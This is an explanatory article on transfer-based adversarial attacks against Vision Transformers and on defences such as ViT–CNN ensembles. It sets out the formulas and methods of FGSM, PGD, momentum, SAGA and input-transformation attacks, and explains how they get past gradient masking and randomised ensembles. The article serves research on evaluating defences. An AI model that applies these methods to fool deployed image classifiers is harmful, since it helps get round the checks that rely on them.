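# Defending Vision Transformers against transferred adversarial attacks

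## Vision Transformers, transfer attacks and how a defence is scored

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into patches and relating the patches to one another. As with other common image classifiers, an attacker who has the network's weights can make it mislabel an image by changing the pixels by amounts a person would barely notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Often the attacker does not need the weights, because an image built to fool one network (the surrogate) may also fool another (the target) that the attacker has never had access to. An attack that relies on this is called a transfer attack. Transfer tends to be weaker between ViTs and the older convolutional networks (CNNs) than within either family, but it does happen, so it is risky to rely on the difference in design as a defence.

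### How a ViT classifies an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image into patches. For example, a photograph 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. One learned matrix, the same for every patch, turns these values into a vector called the patch embedding. The model adds a learned position vector to each embedding, then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, so 197 vectors enter the main part of the network.

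The transformer alternates two operations. In self-attention, every vector takes in a weighted mix of all the vectors, with weights that the network computes from their contents. A small network then processes each vector separately. The base-size model, ViT-B, performs both operations twelve times and has 86 million parameters. At the end, a classifier turns the class token, which by then has gathered information from the whole image, into a score for each label.

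A CNN slides small learned filters over the picture instead. Each filter covers only a neighbourhood, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, so a CNN needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners of the image, while a ViT can do so in its first layer. The CNN's filters also respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT has far less spatial structure built in and, apart from the division into patches, has to learn from its training data nearly everything about how parts of an image are arranged. Papers on transfer attacks most often use ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, as the surrogate.

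### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

Any definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the change, or the attacker could swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which means no pixel value may change by more than ε. Image files generally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write ε as a fraction of 255. If a pixel has a red value of 120, the attacker can set it anywhere from 116 to 124 under a budget of 4/255, and anywhere from 104 to 136 under 16/255. The smaller change is very hard to see, while the larger one can show as a faint texture in smooth areas such as sky. Researchers disagree about which of the two budgets gives a fair test of transfer.

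The attacker can change every value in the image by up to the budget, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many inputs. In a single linear unit with weights $w$, adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input shifts the output by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. With $n$ = 150,528 and ε = 4/255, the shift is about 2,361 times $m$. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, leaving a shift of around 6 times $m$ for weights of similar size. The same method works on deep networks, which are not linear but which Goodfellow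 and colleagues thought were close enough to linear for it to succeed.

Their attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction for the true label $y$ gets worse. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas FGSM holds the weights fixed and computes it with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. FGSM then takes a single step of the full size ε.

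Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

The operator Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack from random starting points inside the budget and used it to generate images for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. Transfer tests commonly use ten steps of 1.6/255 inside a budget of 16/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey of more than a hundred transfer attacks, use these settings for all their attacks that aim at any wrong label.

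Repeating the step makes the attack stronger on the surrogate and can make it weaker everywhere else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, built adversarial images on one CNN, Inception v3, and sent them to another, Inception v4. FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the target 28.2%. The iterated version fooled the surrogate every time, but its success on the target fell to 22.8%. Their explanation is that the iterated attack overfits: it climbs into some peculiarity of the surrogate's loss that the target does not share. Momentum is their remedy. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients,

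$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

and steps along the sign of $g_{t+1}$ instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor μ sets how much of the old direction survives. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that flip back and forth cancel. With momentum the attack still fooled the surrogate every time, and success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%. Many later transfer attacks build on this version.

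### What the attacker can see and what the attacker wants

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. Standard training does not protect a ViT against such an attacker. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran PGD with a budget of about 16/255 against three ViTs trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. All three had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, as did the two ResNets in the same test.

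Query-based attackers lack the target's weights but can send it images and see its outputs. Some of their methods need the target's confidence scores, while others need only the predicted label. Both kinds adjust the image after each query, often over many queries. A pure transfer attack uses neither the target's gradients nor its outputs. The attacker finishes the image on the surrogate and then submits it to the target.

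For many attackers a transfer attack is enough, because surrogates are free. Anyone can download the weights of many image classifiers from public collections, which gives them white-box access to those models. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes this the centre of its case for studying transfer. A company can keep its weights secret, return only labels, limit the rate of requests and watch for suspicious series of queries. These measures block a white-box attack and hinder a query-based one, but they do nothing against an attacker who sends one finished image that looks like any other request.

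Transfer attacks are nonetheless weaker than white-box attacks. A model that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. A defence that withstands white-box attacks therefore also withstands transfer attacks, but the reverse need not be true. Sitawarin and colleagues deliberately aim only for robustness to transfer attacks, because they regard the white-box attacker as unrealistic for most deployed systems and think that defending against one reduces accuracy on ordinary images too much. Their choice is reasonable only while the model's weights stay secret.

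An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. ("Targeted" refers to the label, not to the target model.) Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, transferred seven attacks from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-B. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the strongest produced some wrong label on 65.0% of images and the chosen wrong label on 10.6%. The untargeted figure dropped to 8.2% when they cut the budget to 4/255.

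### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share on adversarial images, and it can be interpreted only alongside the attack and the budget that produced them. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target gets wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that papers differ on whether an image counts towards this rate only if the model classified the original correctly.

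Suppose a target has a clean error of 30%, and a paper reports an attack success rate of 40% with all images counted. Out of 1,000 images the target got 300 wrong before anyone attacked it. Afterwards it gets 400 wrong. If the first 300 are all still among them, the attack broke 100 of the 700 images that were available to break, which is 14.3%. The true figure may be a little higher, since a perturbation sometimes pushes a wrongly labelled image into the right class by accident. If that happened to 20 of the 300, the attack must have broken 120 of the 700, or 17.1%. In general, with $e$ for the clean error, $a$ for the error under attack and $r$ for the share of all images that the attack accidentally repaired, the success rate on images the target first got right is

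$$\frac{a - e + r}{1 - e}$$

Some published results look very much like this. The success rate formula in the survey by Wang and colleagues counts every adversarial image that the target mislabels, and doesn't exclude images that it mislabelled before the attack. Against one of their targets, an adversarially trained model, FGSM scores 40.0%, the iterated version 39.7% and the momentum version 40.6%. We would expect the scores to be this similar if most of the errors were clean errors. Adversarially trained ImageNet models do tend to be inaccurate on ordinary images. For example, the one that Sitawarin and colleagues used for comparison has a clean accuracy of 63.0%.

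The solution is to count only images that were classified correctly before the attack, but studies differ on which models must have been correct. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of models that detect manipulated images, requires this only of the target model. Mahmood and colleagues require it of both the surrogate and the target. The study of shared vulnerabilities keeps only images that all the compared systems classified correctly, which makes its results directly comparable across systems but probably leaves it with easier images than a deployed model would meet. Robust accuracy also depends on which images are counted. If a model has 70% clean accuracy and resists an attack on 90% of the images it first classified correctly, its robust accuracy over the whole test set is about 63%, and an abstract might report either the 90% or the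 63%.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Claiming that a defence works means claiming that no attack within the stated limits will succeed. The failure of a few existing attacks is poor evidence for this, because their designers tuned them to undefended models or older defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, in which the tester knows how the defence works and builds an attack specifically to beat it. Even evaluations intended to be adaptive can miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

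Bad defences most often look good because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel would then almost always leave the classifier's input unchanged, so the gradient would be zero and FGSM would have no sign to follow. But a slightly larger change that carries the value across a rounding boundary would shift that pixel by 32 in the classifier's input.

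*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes two techniques for attacking defences that mask gradients. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step such as rounding or denoising, which returns an image close to its input, the approximation can simply return the input unchanged. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that change the image at random. Nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

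A model can mask its gradients unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on voting ballots whose predictions were so confident that limited numerical precision turned the gradients into zeros. The problem persists in recent defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that clean an image with a learned compression model. The robust accuracy of one collapsed under adaptive attack, while another, built to produce more realistic images, lost only a little.

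A transfer attack does not use the target's gradients, so masking them offers no protection against it. This makes transfer one of the standard tests for masking. If images made on a surrogate fool the target more often than a white-box attack does, something is wrong with the white-box attack. A defence against transfer can also seem stronger than it is if its designers test it only with surrogates that lack the defence. An adaptive transfer attacker knows the defence method but has no access to the target's weights. If the target compresses its images as JPEGs, for example, the attacker can put JPEG compression in front of the surrogate too.

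Carlini and colleagues limit what a defender may hide by following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only a small secret, such as a key, stays private. The secret must be easy to replace after a leak, and queries to the system must not reveal it. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions. A model's weights are hard to replace because that means training again.

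Within these rules, a defender can protect a model in four ways. They can change the training so that the model is harder to fool. They can alter the input before it reaches the model, using compression, blurring or a learned denoiser. They can combine the predictions of several models, in the hope that one perturbation will not fool them all. They can also keep something secret, for instance a key that scrambles every image in both training and use, which can leave the attacker without a surrogate that resembles the target.

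## An ensemble of a transformer and a convolutional network

If an image that fools a ViT often fails to fool a CNN, a defender could improve robustness by using both. In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues measured how often attacks transfer between the two families, built a two-model defence based on the results, and then designed an attack that breaks it when the attacker has the weights of both models. The defence held up much better against attackers without the weights, but the tests left out the simplest transfer attacker, who downloads public models and builds adversarial images on those.

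### The transfer matrices

Call the surrogate $C_i$, the target $C_j$ and the attack on the surrogate $A_{C_i}$. Mahmood and colleagues took $m$ = 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and defined the transferability from $C_i$ to $C_j$ as

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\,\right]$$

This is the attack success rate on the target. For each pair, they ran FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack and kept the highest rate. The budget was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and about 16/255 on ImageNet.

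They compared ViTs with two groups of CNNs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). BiT models are trained in the same two stages as the ViTs, first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then on the target dataset. The table gives some of the results, with ResNet-56 as the ResNet on the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Surrogate → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
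|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50x1 → ViT-L-16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| ViT-L-16 → BiT-50x1 | 42.5% | 47.6% | 40.0% |
| ResNet → ViT-L-16 | 5.3% | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| ViT-L-16 → ResNet | 13.0% | 9.9% | 43.7% |
| BiT-50x1 → ResNet | 7.0% | 4.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet → BiT-50x1 | 22.5% | 31.4% | 55.3% |
| ViT-B-16 → ViT-L-16 | 88.9% | 93.2% | 89.1% |

One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of these figures, but the paper's results caption and worked examples match the direction given here.

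Attacks built on a ViT fool a BiT model far more often than attacks built on a BiT model fool a ViT, and more than seven times as often on CIFAR-10. The same asymmetry holds between ViTs and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, attacks built on a ResNet fool the ViT slightly more often than the reverse.

Transfer is also weak and lopsided between ResNets and BiT models, although both are CNNs. Even between two BiT models of different sizes, attacks transferred on only 24.9% of ImageNet images in one direction and 28.0% in the other. Resolution matters too. Attacks made on a ViT-L-16 that takes 512×512-pixel images fooled the smaller ViT-B-16 28.0% of the time and ResNet-50 28.4% of the time, so whether the target was a transformer made almost no difference in this case. The matrices show that attacks often fail to transfer between models that differ in some important way, but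 they don't isolate self-attention as the reason.

### Later measurements of the asymmetry

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) also found publicly available ViTs harder to fool with transferred images than CNNs. They link this to the ViTs' weaker reliance on fine, high-frequency patterns. They built the images with FGSM because earlier work had found that single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones. The ImageNet figures from Mahmood and colleagues partly support this. From ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50, FGSM succeeded on 44.0% of images, PGD on 21.0% and the momentum attack on 43.4%. In the other direction, the figures were 22.2%, 7.3% and 23.8%. But from ViT-L-16 to BiT-50x1 on CIFAR-10, the momentum attack reached 42.5% and FGSM only 21.5%, so a test with FGSM alone can understate transfer by half. The ViT was the better surrogate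 under all three attacks in both pairings.

Defences can preserve the asymmetry in transfer or remove it. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured transfer between defended models on CIFAR-10, including a BiT model that applies a random transformation to each image and a ViT-L-16 with a mild form of adversarial training. Only 0.8% of the adversarial images built on the BiT model fooled the ViT, while 47.6% of those built on the ViT fooled the BiT model. When the CNN was instead a ResNet-164 with the same adversarial training as the ViT, the rates were nearly equal, at 12.1% from ResNet to ViT and 14.0% from ViT to ResNet.

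In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models on four collections of medical images. They report that attacks transferred between ViTs on 91.1% to 93.4% of images and between CNNs on 72.0% to 82.4%. The study didn't test transfer between ViTs and CNNs, so these figures have little relevance to an ensemble of the two.

The figures are doubtful even as measurements within a family. Curl and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. Such models have little chance of naming a skin disease correctly, so they probably got most images wrong before any attack, and the success rate counts every wrong answer. The results hardly changed when the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, which again suggests that the models were making errors without the attack. The CNN average stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%,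 and the ViT average between 91.4% and 92.8%.

### Choosing a model at random

Mahmood and colleagues combined models by random selection, in which the defence picks one model at random for each image and returns its answer. They rejected majority voting because an attacker can defeat it without fooling every member. They also decided against rejecting every image on which the models disagree, because this throws out many unaltered images. Their ensemble paired ViT-L-16 with the largest BiT model they had for each dataset. They left out ResNets because of their lower clean accuracy. The pair's average clean accuracy was 98.2% on CIFAR-10, 92.83% on CIFAR-100 and 85.37% on ImageNet, about what its members achieve alone.

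The transfer figures make this look promising. Suppose an attacker on ImageNet has the weights of the ViT, here the 512-pixel version, and attacks that model alone. The momentum attack fools the ViT every time, and 26.3% of the resulting images also fool the BiT model. Since the defence uses each model half the time, the expected success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(26.3\%) = 63.15\%$$

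This leaves a robust accuracy of 36.85%, compared with 0% for either model alone. Mahmood and colleagues present the calculation to show that it wrongly assumes the attacker will attack only one model at a time.

The calculation also shows that even if no image transferred between the models, robust accuracy against this attacker would be only 50%, because the attack would succeed whenever the defence picked the attacked model. The defence hides only one random bit per image, much less than an ensemble whose members use secret keys would hide. The attacker can also send the same image again. If the image fools exactly one of the two models and the defence makes a new random choice each time, at least one of three attempts will succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%.

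### SAGA, an attack on both models at once

To break the ensemble, Mahmood and colleagues designed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA). It takes repeated small steps, as PGD does, but follows a blend of the gradients of all the models. With $K$ for the set of CNNs and $V$ for the set of ViTs, the blend is

$$G_{blend} = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

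and each step moves the image along the sign of $G_{blend}$. Here $L$ is a model's loss and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each model counts. The term $\phi_v$ is a map of the ViT's attention. To compute it, the attacker multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers, which estimates how strongly each part of the picture feeds into the output, and then multiplies the result by the image. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the attack concentrates on the regions the ViT attends to.

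SAGA succeeded against the random-selection ensemble on 74.0% of images from CIFAR-10, 84.4% from CIFAR-100 and 91.8% from ImageNet. The detailed results in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* imply a slightly lower ImageNet figure of 87.3%. With either figure, most of the 36.85% is lost.

These rates are averages over the two models, so they do not give the share of images that fool both. On CIFAR-10, SAGA fooled the ViT on 72.7% of images and the BiT model on 75.3%, so between 48.0% and 72.7% of images fooled both.

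The attack's success depends heavily on the weights $\alpha$. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT model's robust accuracy fell to 0.1%, but the ViT's was still 94.9%. To fool both models, Mahmood and colleagues had to weight the ViT's gradient by 0.9998 and the BiT model's by 0.0002. Presumably the BiT model's gradients were so much larger that they dominated the sum. An attack that averages the gradients can therefore make a mixed ensemble look far safer than it is.

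### Mixing defences as a game

The defender can sometimes do better than choosing each model half the time. In the ImageNet example, an attack on the ViT leaves the BiT model with 73.7% robust accuracy, and an attack on the BiT model leaves the ViT with 86.5%. If the defence picks the ViT with probability $p$, its robust accuracy is $0.737(1-p)$ under the first attack and $0.865p$ under the second. The two are equal at $p$ = 0.46, where robust accuracy is 39.8% under either attack. An even split gives 36.85% in the worst case. This improvement assumes that the attacker has only these two attacks. SAGA leaves the ViT with 13.3% and the BiT model with 12.0%, so no choice of $p$ can give more than 13.3% against it.

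Rathbun and colleagues extended this reasoning to larger collections of attacks and defences. They record the robust accuracy $R_{d,a}$ of every defence $d$ under every attack $a$, then look for the probabilities $\lambda_d$ that give the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_{\lambda,\, r}\; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \lambda_d R_{d,a} \geq r \;\text{ for every attack } a, \qquad \sum_d \lambda_d = 1$$

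Linear programming can solve this quickly. The attacker in these experiments knows every model's weights and can use attacks that combine the gradients of two defences, as SAGA does.

On CIFAR-10, the best single defence, the adversarially trained ResNet-164, had a robust accuracy of 45%. Choosing one of seven defences at random gave 51.64% with equal probabilities and 56.37% with optimised ones. Letting the system also combine several models' outputs on the same image raised robust accuracy to 62.94%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The paper's summary reports 63% robust accuracy and 96.2% clean accuracy, but the 96.2% comes from a different configuration, whose robust accuracy was 61.24%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 11% for the best single defence.

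The ResNet-164 had an optimal probability of 36.5%. Surprisingly, the next 27.0% went to a spiking network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, even though it had a robust accuracy of 0% when attacked directly. It was useful because attacks on the other models often failed to fool it. The adversarially trained ViT got only 3.5%, but it got 30.4% on Tiny ImageNet, so its value depends a great deal on which other models are in the ensemble.

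The guarantee covers only the attacks in the defender's table, and a new attack can greatly reduce robust accuracy. Rathbun and colleagues, for example, took a ViT-L-16 and a BiT model trained on Tiny ImageNet and had the pair reject any image on which the two disagreed. The pair had 85.3% robust accuracy against a blended-gradient attack, mainly, it seems, because the two models made different mistakes. Robust accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers added a second stage to the attack, which pushes both models towards a wrong label that one of them has already produced.

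### Attackers without the weights

Mahmood and colleagues did not expect the ensemble to resist SAGA. They argue for it as a defense against attackers who cannot see the weights, and they tested it against two kinds of such attackers.

The first attack was RayS, a query attack that uses only the model's output labels, with 10,000 queries per image. Single models did badly against it. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 had 14.5% robust accuracy and ResNet-56 had 0.8%. The ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from switching between models at random rather than from the differences between them. RayS adjusts each image according to earlier answers, and random switching makes those answers inconsistent. An attacker who knew this could repeat each query to find out how both models respond. Mahmood and colleagues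 ran RayS without that change, so their result is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an adaptive query attack.

The second attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images and could query the defence to get its labels for them. The attacker trained a surrogate on those labels, generated adversarial images against it and submitted them to the defence. The ensemble kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. The final step is a transfer attack, but this attacker has more information than a pure transfer attacker because the surrogate is trained on the defence's labels.

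The surrogate here was a ViT-B-32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had done best in smaller trials where the attacker had 10% of the training data and the target was a single ViT-L-16. In those trials, it lowered the target's robust accuracy to 53.0%. The same architecture without pretraining left it at 92.4%, which is worse for the attacker than the 84.4% for VGG-16, an older CNN. So a surrogate from the target's own family was of little use without similar training. This is a small obstacle in practice because pretrained ViTs are free to download.

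The transfer matrix suggests that such a download could do more damage than the 57% implies. In the CIFAR-10 matrix, momentum attacks built on ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-L-16 on 75.5% of images and BiT-101x3 on 62.0%. Those are the ensemble's two members, so a random choice between them would keep about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(24.5\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(38.0\%) = 31.25\%$$

This is only an estimate, since the two experiments used different sets of images and trained their surrogates differently. The source of the labels probably explains little of the gap, because the ensemble labels 98.2% of ordinary images correctly. If the estimate is roughly right, an attacker who trains a public ViT on the same task would beat the defence more often than the attacker in the experiment, without querying it. The same calculation for ImageNet, with the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 as surrogate, gives a robust accuracy of 54.3%.

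### Surrogates from both families

A pure transfer attacker can also use SAGA's main idea by downloading a ViT and a CNN, blending their gradients, and hoping that an image that fools both will fool the hidden ensemble. Mahmood and colleagues did not try this. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists several attacks from 2022 to 2024 that such an attacker could use. They are designed for groups of surrogates, and one adapts how it combines the models.

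The closest evidence comes from Rathbun and colleagues, who tested every attack on every defence, including defences not used to build it. The table shows the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences against adversarial images built using the adversarially trained ResNet-164, the adversarially trained ViT-L-16, and both together.

| Target, not used in building the attack | ResNet alone | ViT alone | Both |
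|---|---|---|---|
| BiT with one random transformation | 91.5% | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| BiT with five random transformations | 87.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Spiking network converted from a CNN | 68.0% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| Spiking network trained directly | 59.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Two-stage defence with a ViT as final classifier | 75.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |

Adding the ViT to the ResNet helped the attacker against every target, but the ViT alone was at least as good a surrogate as the pair in all five rows, even against the BiT models, which are CNNs. Each cell appears to be based on about 200 images, so differences of two or three points are not meaningful. This result fits the asymmetry in the 2021 matrices, where the ViT was usually the better surrogate for attacking the other family.

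Blending also weakens the attack on each of the models it uses. The ViT kept 28.5% robust accuracy when attacked alone and 40.5% when the attack had to fool the ResNet as well. Even with full access to three undefended models, a ResNet-164, a ViT-L-16 and a spiking network, the blended attack left them with 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5% robust accuracy respectively. Rathbun and colleagues concluded that their method does not scale well beyond two models. Newer ways of combining gradients may do better, and adversarially trained surrogates behave differently from ordinary ones, so it is unclear from these results how well a mix of ordinary public models would work.

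Curl and colleagues report a more impressive gain from combining surrogates, with 92.3% success on models other than the surrogate, versus about 81% for attacks built on one model. But their combined attack used the gradients of every model in a family and was tested on that same family. The attack therefore seems to have used the target's own gradients, in which case the 92.3% does not measure transfer.

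The attacker may not need a second surrogate. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* that images built on ViTs transfer poorly because standard attacks make bad use of the model. They first ran the momentum attack on DeiT, a family of ViTs of several sizes, and found that images built on the 86-million-parameter version transferred less well to ResNet-152 and ViT-L than images built on the 5-million-parameter version. This was surprising because one would expect the larger model, with its richer features, to be the better surrogate.

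Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the standard attack's use of only the final class token, the vector from which a ViT's answer is computed. Each block of the network produces its own version of this token, and the final classifier can be applied to those as well. A ViT with twelve blocks therefore contains twelve classifiers, and their attack targets all of them together. The first six have an accuracy close to zero, so Naseer and colleagues train a small added module that makes the earlier tokens usable by the final classifier. They report that the resulting images transfer much better to both CNNs and other ViTs.

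If they are right, the ViT-to-CNN figures in the 2021 matrices are low partly because the attacks of the time were weaker. This would be a particular problem for the random-selection ensemble, because attacks crafted on one downloaded ViT already fool the ViT member easily, and a better attack on that same surrogate would fool the CNN member more often too.

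## A 2026 benchmark of attacks from ResNet-50 on transformers

In the 2021 transfer matrices, the best of three attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 on 23.8% of ImageNet images. In February 2026, the survey by Wang, Ge and colleagues reported that a newer attack fooled a ViT 90.6% of the time with a similar budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in July that results at this budget partly measure damage to the image, not only weaknesses that models share. When they ran the same attack at 4/255, it fooled a ViT on 8.2% of images. A defender hoping a transformer will resist attacks built on CNNs has to decide which of these results applies.

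### How the benchmark works

Wang, Ge and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a set that many transfer studies use in place of ImageNet. They made adversarial versions, usually using ResNet-50 as the source model, and tested them on four CNNs (including ResNet-50), four transformers and five defended systems, among them an adversarially trained model and a diffusion purifier. They released their code as the TransferAttack toolkit, which the July study also used.

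The four transformers differ in how much they resemble a CNN. PiT and Visformer simplify the attention or mix in convolutions, and Swin restricts attention to small windows. The fourth, a plain ViT, was the hardest undefended target for almost every attack built on ResNet-50.

The benchmark's success rate includes errors the target would have made without an attack, but for the undefended ViT these probably add only about five percentage points. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) used only images that their ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attack. They measured a success rate of 2.3% for a plain iterated attack from ResNet-50, compared with 7.5% in the benchmark.

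The survey sorts its attacks into six families according to what the attacker changes.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Best result on the plain ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How the attack computes gradients and accumulates them over the steps | 68.4% (MEF) |
| Input transformation | The image, before the surrogate processes it | 90.6% (OPS) |
| Advanced objective | The loss, often so as to disrupt the surrogate's internal features | 52.7% (BFA) |
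| Model-related, on ResNet-50 | The surrogate's weights, or the route by which gradients flow back through it | 75.3% (DRA) |
| Generation-based | The procedure: a trained network produces the perturbation | 56.3% (DSVA) |
| Ensemble | The number of surrogates | 53.7% (MBA) |

An attacker can combine several families of attacks, and Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against treating comparisons between them as a ranking. Two of the entries also relied on more than an ordinary ResNet-50. DSVA trains its generator with features from self-supervised transformers, and DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. The survey found that several newer attacks do no better than older ones in the same family, which it attributes to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

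### From 7.5% to 90.6%

The table follows five attacks from ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a CNN and the other targets are transformers.

| Attack | Main idea | VGG-16 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated gradient steps | 36.5% | 14.4% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 57.9% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| DIM | Random resizing | 71.0% | 49.5% | 45.3% | 39.7% | 27.5% |
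| MEF | Flat regions of the loss | 95.3% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Random transformations and noise | 98.8% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 90.6% |

DIM and OPS both build on the momentum attack, while MEF uses momentum but no resizing, so not every row builds on the one before it.

All four improvements involve some form of averaging. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part $s$ that other models would share and a part $r_i$ that is peculiar to ResNet-50 and changes whenever the attacker alters the input slightly. The average over $N$ altered inputs is

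$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

If the $r_i$ vary independently around zero, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so twenty samples cut it to about 22% of its single-sample size. The attack then takes only the sign of the result, so a pixel moves in the shared direction only where $s$ outweighs what remains of the second term. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, so the sketch can't predict success rates, but it explains why such different tricks all help.

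Momentum averages the gradients of successive steps, and it nearly doubles success on the ViT. DIM also randomly resizes the image before each gradient calculation and pads it to a fixed size, so the content's position and scale change slightly each time. Patterns that fool ResNet-50 only when they line up exactly with its filters produce a different gradient at each step, and averaging largely cancels those gradients. The patterns that remain must work at several positions and sizes, so they are more likely to fool a ViT, which divides the image along its own grid.

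MEF looks for an adversarial image around which the surrogate's loss stays high. In the first version of the attack, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, draw 20 random points around the current image at each step and maximise

$$E(J) - \lambda\,\sigma(J)$$

where $E(J)$ is the mean loss over the points, $\sigma(J)$ is its standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises variation. The points can lie up to twice the budget away from the image. Before computing each gradient, the attack moves the point slightly in a direction that should lower this score, so that it prepares for something close to the worst case nearby. It estimates that direction from gradients it has already computed, which avoids extra work.

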